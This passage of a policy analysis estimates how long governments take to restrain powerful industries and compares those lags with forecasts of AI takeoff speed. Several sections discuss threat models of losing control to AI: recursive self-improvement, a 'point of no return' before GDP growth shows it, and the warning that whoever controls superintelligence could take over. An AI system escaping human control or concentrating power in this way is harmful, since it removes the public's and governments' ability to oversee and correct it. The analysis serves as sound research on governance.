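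The data are also biased towards short lags in recent cases, because a lag that began in 2015 cannot yet have lasted 40 years. The Kaplan-Meier method corrects for this when the unfinished case is in the table, but people are more likely to notice a recent case, and so include it, if the state has already acted. A quicker first order also need not mean a quicker result, since government action has not yet had a demonstrated effect in any of the seven cases since 2010.

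### Other published estimates

In June 2013 the independent researcher Gwern Branwen compiled notes on how quickly Western legislatures respond to new technology. He complained that most research on regulatory lag concerned heavily regulated industries such as utilities and insurance, and worked out several other cases himself:

- **Telephone hacking.** People had discovered how to make free calls by the mid-1960s and were selling devices for it by 1971. Congress passed its main computer crime laws in the mid-1980s, and serious enforcement began around 1990.
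- **High-frequency trading.** Computers could trade shares at very high speed from about 1998, and the practice grew quickly from 2005. By 2013 the SEC had introduced trading halts, but Congress had passed no law on it.
- **Self-driving cars.** Several vehicles completed a desert race organised by the American military's research agency in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011.

Gwern concluded that responses take about as long as political cycles, and that an AI takeoff lasting five years or more might escape meaningful political control. His range of years to decades agrees with the 19 cases, but his examples are few and do not all measure the same thing. For example, Nevada passed its self-driving car law at Google's urging, and the law gave companies a way to test their cars, so it is weak evidence of how long a state takes to restrain a company that objects.

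Longterm Wiki's *Institutional Adaptation Speed Model*, last updated in January 2026, gives a more precise-looking range of 15 to 70 years. It compares the decade of each technology's "first major impact" with the decade of its "first comprehensive regulation".

| Technology | Stated lag in years | Counted from | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60–70 | 1900s | 1960s or 1970s |
| Aviation | 30–40 | 1920s | 1950s or 1960s |
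| Nuclear power | 20–30 | 1950s | 1970s |
| Internet | 20–30 | 1990s | 2010s or 2020s, unfinished |
| Social media | 15–20 | 2000s | 2020s, unfinished |

Longterm Wiki does not link any row of its table to a source. Its references include Collingridge's book and a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, but none appears to be a history of cars, aircraft or nuclear power.

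The long lags depend on the word "comprehensive", which the model doesn't define. If the aviation lag ended with the first federal safety law, in 1926, it would be six years at most instead of 30–40. Britain's speed limits for steam vehicles already applied to the first petrol cars, and Congress put atomic energy under government control in 1946, before there was a nuclear power industry. The last two rows have the opposite problem, because they give a final length for responses that are still under way.

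Longterm Wiki's conclusions also contradict its own figures. It states that faster technologies create longer gaps, but its lags get shorter from cars to social media. Its formula for the speed of adaptation combines guesses about urgency, resources, coordination and opposition, and puts the EU AI Act's progress at 1.35 per cent of the needed change a year. Longterm Wiki calls that consistent with the Act's actual timeline of five to six years, but at that rate the change would take about 74 years.

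The choice of end date matters just as much for a single event. Failure First's *Active Research* counts about 82 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 to the Volcker Rule, a restriction on banks' trading, in July 2015. The main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, took 22 months, and the bank rescue took 18 days. All three figures are correct, but only the first two measure how long the government took to restrain the banks.

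Failure First's comparison of AI with other industries has a different fault. It compares AI's 5.6 years with the one to three years it takes to approve a new type of aircraft and the three to seven it takes to approve a new class of drug. These products can't be sold until they are approved, so those times are delays rather than lags.

Research on pollution provides a fairer comparison. For each of four cases, including the poisoning of vultures by the drug diclofenac, *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* dates the first sign of harm to wildlife, the identification of the chemical responsible, and the restriction of its use. The delays ranged from years to several decades, much like those for economic power, although these four cases are also well known because the harm was severe.

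## Comparing the estimate with AI takeoff speeds

A state that takes seven years to use a binding power would act in good time if AI took 30 years to transform the economy, but far too late if it took one year. Forecasts of AI takeoff cover that range. Forecasters disagree partly about AI itself and partly about where a takeoff starts and ends.

### Two definitions of takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by capability, as the time it takes a machine to go from roughly human-level intelligence to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A reader's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), add that a slow takeoff leaves people time to adapt, while in a fast one they must rely on whatever they prepared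 beforehand.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would mean faster growth than the world has ever seen.

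Authors define fast and slow takeoffs differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades, so a five-year takeoff is slow for them but moderate for Bostrom. The calculations below use years instead of these labels.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of something before a better one, and a worse version of a very capable AI would still be very useful. If he is right, AI will change the world a great deal before the most powerful systems exist, and governments will have some warning. Critics point to chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but no advanced technology. They argue that a system with most of the necessary parts may achieve little until the last one is in place. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies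 will try to make every version of their AI useful.

### Losing control before growth shows

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using economic growth as the measure. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come before GDP accelerates. New AI abilities raise output only after companies have designed products, built factories and displaced established competitors. Gaining political control may take less time, and may need only one very capable system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. Automating millions of jobs, by contrast, requires AI that is cheaper than the workers. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

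As a historical precedent, Kokotajlo notes that European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700. Yet world output still seemed close to its old trend, and the industrial revolution was about sixty years away. One reply was that growth already looked unusual by then, since Britain's population grew by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example, but he still thinks GDP is a poor guide to when control might be lost.

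Kokotajlo's objection to measuring takeoff by GDP growth is persuasive for economic power. OpenAI's annualised revenue of just over $20 billion in 2025 was about 0.02 per cent of world output. It could grow tenfold without visibly changing world GDP, so a government that waited for the growth statistics could lose much of its warning time. Kokotajlo suggests the share prices of AI companies as a better sign, though he thinks they have some of the same faults.

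### Forecasts from months to decades

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to his chapter, gives his basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which most of the effort starts to come from the system itself. Each improvement then helps produce the next, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

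The guide's author doubts that this would happen quickly. For example, if Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, making its search engine 10 per cent faster to use saves them only 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes hardly any sooner. By the time developers reached human-level AI, they would probably also have used up the easy gains Bostrom expected from buying more hardware or letting the AI read the internet.

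Tom Davidson modelled takeoff using trends in computing power and predicted something between these views. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times faster. This difference has little effect on total research while AI does only a small share of it. Suppose people do 100 units of research and AI does one, and that each year human research grows by 5 per cent and AI research grows tenfold.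 The total rises from 101 to 115 after one year, 210 after two and about 1,100 after three. The example assumes that AI can replace researchers in every part of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that need lengthy experiments, such as drug development.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives a less definite forecast. It estimates that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold each year. AI's abilities might grow just as fast, or by only a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. Recursive self-improvement could push growth above its present exponential rate. The researchers expect physical limits to slow it eventually, but do not know when. They also estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold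 a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Falling costs could spread AI's present abilities widely, in which case any lasting concentration of power would have to come from the newest systems or from control of the hardware.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to reform the institutions behind such delays, so they don't treat the delays as permanent. Two of them earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, economic power could take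 decades to build up, although a few suppliers might become dominant sooner.

The amount of warning also depends on when takeoff begins. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. A survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. That survey dates from 2023, before the AI systems of the past two years, and the 69-year gap between its answers shows how much they depend on the wording of the question.

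### How far AI has automated AI research

The fastest forecasts depend on AI taking over AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

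A follow-up that OpenAI published on 18 November measures how much agents speed up its research and where they remain unreliable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

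Whether partial automation leads to an explosion depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe it using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without any extra people or computing power if:

*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

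Here *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, *b* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities, and *c* is the effect of those abilities on the rate of improvement. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If *c* rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. These values are invented. Real values can fall when researchers run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

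Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate on its own only if each one-unit rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. This rough calculation suggests that a takeoff driven by AI research had not begun by September 2026 but could begin soon. They also warn that AI could become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. In that case a few companies could pull far ahead of their competitors while the wider economy changed little, much as Kokotajlo fears.

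### The chance of a timely response

A response is timely if the lag is no longer than the warning window. The Kaplan-Meier curve for the 19 cases gives *S*(*t*), the share of cases still waiting after *t* years, so for a window of *w* years:

chance of a timely response = 1 − *S*(*w*)

The curve for binding power is at 0.456 after ten years, so the chance of a response by then is 54 per cent. The one-year and four-year windows represent the faster forecasts, the ten-year window is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated decade, and the 30-year window suits a world in which the speed of change depends on organisations. The table counts from the first official complaint and assumes that the complaint comes at the start of the window.

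| Response | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First law | 13% | 35% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Binding power | 21% | 32% | 54% | 80% |
| Binding power, with later outcomes for AT&T, IBM and Microsoft | 11% | 21% | 38% | 72% |
| Measurable effect | 5% | 11% | 22% | 48% |
| Emergency action | 5% | 19% | 42% | 80% |

A binding power is more likely than a first law within one year, because some governments could use laws they already had. All six binding responses within four years were oil taxes or American antitrust settlements, and the settlements with AT&T and IBM left those companies dominant. The third row excludes these early settlements, so it is a better guide to how soon a government could restrain a powerful company that resists.

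Chance alone makes these figures very uncertain. The second row's 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Greenwood's formula, are roughly 3 to 39 per cent for one year, 11 to 52 for four, 31 to 77 for ten and 61 to 100 for thirty. The one-year and four-year ranges overlap, so the difference between those two estimates is also very uncertain.

Emergency action needs a different calculation because it starts with a shock instead of a complaint. Counting from the first in 1933 to 2026, the five modern emergencies described earlier average about one quick American response every 19 years. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a window of *w* years is 1 − e^(−*w*/18.6), which gives the last row. The list of emergencies is incomplete, so the true rate is probably higher. But hardly any of these measures restrained a company that objected, so the rate of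 responses that do is probably much lower. Once a suitable shock occurs, a one-year window may be long enough, since all five responses took less than a year.

When the length of the window is uncertain, it is better to average the chances of a binding response than to average the window lengths. If all four lengths are equally likely, the average chance is 47 per cent. The average window is just over 11 years, and the curve gives a 61 per cent chance for a window of that length. The second method is too optimistic because the extra years in a very long window raise the chance only a little, while a very short window lowers it a lot.

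### If the warning comes before takeoff

The window can open before takeoff if officials recognise the danger early. The next table shows how an earlier start changes the chance of a binding response. Its last row covers a government that, when takeoff begins, has already left a complaint unanswered for two years.

| First official complaint | 1-year takeoff | 4-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff | 30-year takeoff |
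|---|---|---|---|---|
| When takeoff begins | 21% | 32% | 54% | 80% |
| Five years before takeoff | 49% | 54% | 67% | 87% |
| Two years before takeoff, with no response so far | near 0% | 25% | 43% | 71% |

Five years' warning more than doubles the chance that governments respond in time to a one-year takeoff, but makes little difference in a 30-year one. Early recognition therefore helps most in fast takeoffs, the scenarios people find hardest to take seriously.

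The last row is lower than the first, even though the complaint came earlier, because the quickest responses are no longer possible. Of the cases in the table, 68 per cent had no response after two years and 51 per cent had none after six. A case with no response after two years therefore has a one-in-four chance of getting one in the next four years (1 − 0.51/0.68). The real chance is higher than the near-zero figure, which arises because no case in this small sample ended in its third year, but two years of warning still don't help a government that doesn't use them.

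### Would lags shrink as AI speeds up?

All these figures assume that governments will take as long to respond to AI as they did to railways, oil and the internet. The main reason to expect this is that much of the lag comes from schedules and procedures. Elections come at fixed intervals, courts hear appeals in turn, and agencies must give notice before they act. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on a Covid-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the American drug regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They compare rapid technological progress under unchanged institutions to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If technology progressed ten times as fast, a seven-year lag would contain 70 years of progress at the old rate.

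The opposing view is that governments respond to the size of a disturbance. Congress passed its pandemic relief in 16 days, and raised the top income tax rate from 7 to 67 per cent between 1913 and 1917. On this view, if AI disrupts the economy faster, voters and officials will notice sooner and legislators will make time to respond.

The seven cases with growth figures allow a rough test of whether lags shrink when industries grow faster. In a plot of the logarithm of the lag against the logarithm of the industry's doubling time, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.2. A slope of zero would mean that growth made no difference to the lag, and a slope of one would mean that halving the doubling time halved the lag, so the result seems to favour the view that lags shrink.

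There are good reasons to distrust this result. The three slowest-growing industries are also the three oldest cases, from a time when governments had few agencies. The doubling times are averages over the lag, so a longer lag includes more of an industry's slower later years and tends to produce a longer doubling time. The pattern is also much weaker among the four internet cases. Alibaba's revenue doubled almost twice as fast as Google's did during the European case, but the Chinese lag was only one year shorter.

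AI itself provides a further check. For OpenAI's doubling time of about seven months, the line predicts a lag of about a year, and the median of 3.2 doublings predicts just under two years. Almost three years after the first competition inquiries, no government is known to have used a binding power against the market power of a company that mainly develops AI. This is only one case, but so far it suggests that fast growth has not shortened the lag as much as the older cases imply.

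The difference matters a great deal. Suppose AI compresses a 30-year window into three years:

- If lags stay fixed, the chance of a binding response falls from 80 to 32 per cent.
- If they shrink threefold, the three-year window is worth nine years, and the chance is 54 per cent.
- If they shrink tenfold, the chance stays at 80 per cent.

The middle case seems the most plausible, because only parts of the lag can shrink. The decision stage is the most flexible, since a legislature can choose to debate a bill tomorrow. Recognition may also become quicker if AI causes obvious job losses or accidents, but less so if power builds up inside a few companies. Enforcement is the hardest stage to shorten because companies have a right to appeal.

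Faster decisions may also be worse. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its actual pace. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

### Could AI speed up government?

Governments could use AI to work faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments start building AI tools for advice and negotiation now, and remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. AI could help a lot in antitrust, where investigators must read huge numbers of documents and model how a market would behave without the disputed conduct.

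The steps that AI does not speed up limit how much faster a government can respond. Suppose a seven-year response consists of three years of analysis and drafting and four years of votes, hearings and appeals. If AI makes the analysis and drafting ten times faster, the total falls to 4.3 years, and it cannot fall below four without changes to the votes, hearings and appeals. In the Google Shopping case, settlement talks took more than two of the six and a half years, and better analysis might not have shortened them.

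Companies would have the same tools, and probably better ones. Standard Oil and IBM could already overwhelm a court with evidence, and AI makes it much cheaper to produce legal arguments. A government might also have to buy its AI from the companies it was trying to restrain. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some problems will arise before trustworthy superintelligent advice is available, and that it matters who gets access to it first. AI will shorten lags most where a government controls its own AI systems and has already simplified its procedures, and few governments are close to meeting both conditions.

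### Political power and the length of the window

AI companies could also gain political power sooner than railways or oil companies did, which would give governments less time to act before the companies became too powerful to check. Callander models how any growing industry gains political power. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and warn that whoever controls superintelligence could take over. If political influence cut the time governments have to respond from ten years to four, the chance of a binding response would fall from 54 to 32 per cent.

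The real fall could be steeper, because the calculation treats the lag and the window as independent. A company that gains influence quickly shortens the window and can also lengthen the lag, by blocking bills or paying for longer court cases. On the other hand, AI companies may make enemies as they grow, as the railways and Standard Oil did, but their opponents would need time to organise and might not have enough if the window is short.

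### Powers prepared in advance

A government can avoid part of the lag by creating the necessary power before it needs it. To give some idea of how much time this saves, the next table sorts 18 of the cases by whether the law that the state eventually used already existed at the first complaint. It leaves out the AI case, which combines antitrust with tax.

| Legal position at first complaint | Cases | Median time to binding power | Response within 4 years | Response within 10 years |
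|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law already existed | 8 | 5 years | 38% | 75% |
| New law needed | 10 | 11 years | 30% | 40% |

Having a law already in place roughly halved the median lag. It made little difference to the share of responses that came within four years, because three oil taxes passed almost at once, and those governments could tax companies that couldn't pump the same oil anywhere else. The groups are small, and the one with existing laws includes the weak settlements with IBM and AT&T. Still, passing laws in advance is the most practical way to shorten the lag that the record offers. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect within hours, under a law that Congress had passed in 2018, although Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* cites the order as evidence that AI is moving faster than institutions.

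Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose preparing such powers for AI. They want governments to hire experts, set up secure testing, gain access to information and create flexible legal powers, while avoiding strict rules for now. These preparations take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They would support almost any amount of public spending on this, since the cost is small compared with the stakes. They oppose detailed rules written in advance because governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress regulated home recording of music, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost immediately.

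Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favours a gradual approach, in which transparency laws produce the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves no time for a second round of laws. The cases support this objection, because only about 20 per cent of first laws came within two years of the first complaint, and Amodei's plan needs at least two laws in succession.

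Giving governments powers in advance has its own risks. The official in charge of export controls could act against Anthropic without consulting another agency, and a government could use the same freedom to punish a critic or favour a competitor. A power designed for one problem may also be useless for another. A government can use export controls to keep a model from foreign users, but not to tax its profits or break up the company that owns it. To address concentrations of economic power, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest acting now to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and to keep advanced AI available to many parties.

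Gladstone's Act of 1844 created a power in advance, but it failed partly because nobody could tell which railways met its profit threshold. Plans for AI face the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate does not show that the second threshold is near, because it covers only tasks that would take a person a few hours. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but competition gives each of them a reason to keep that private.
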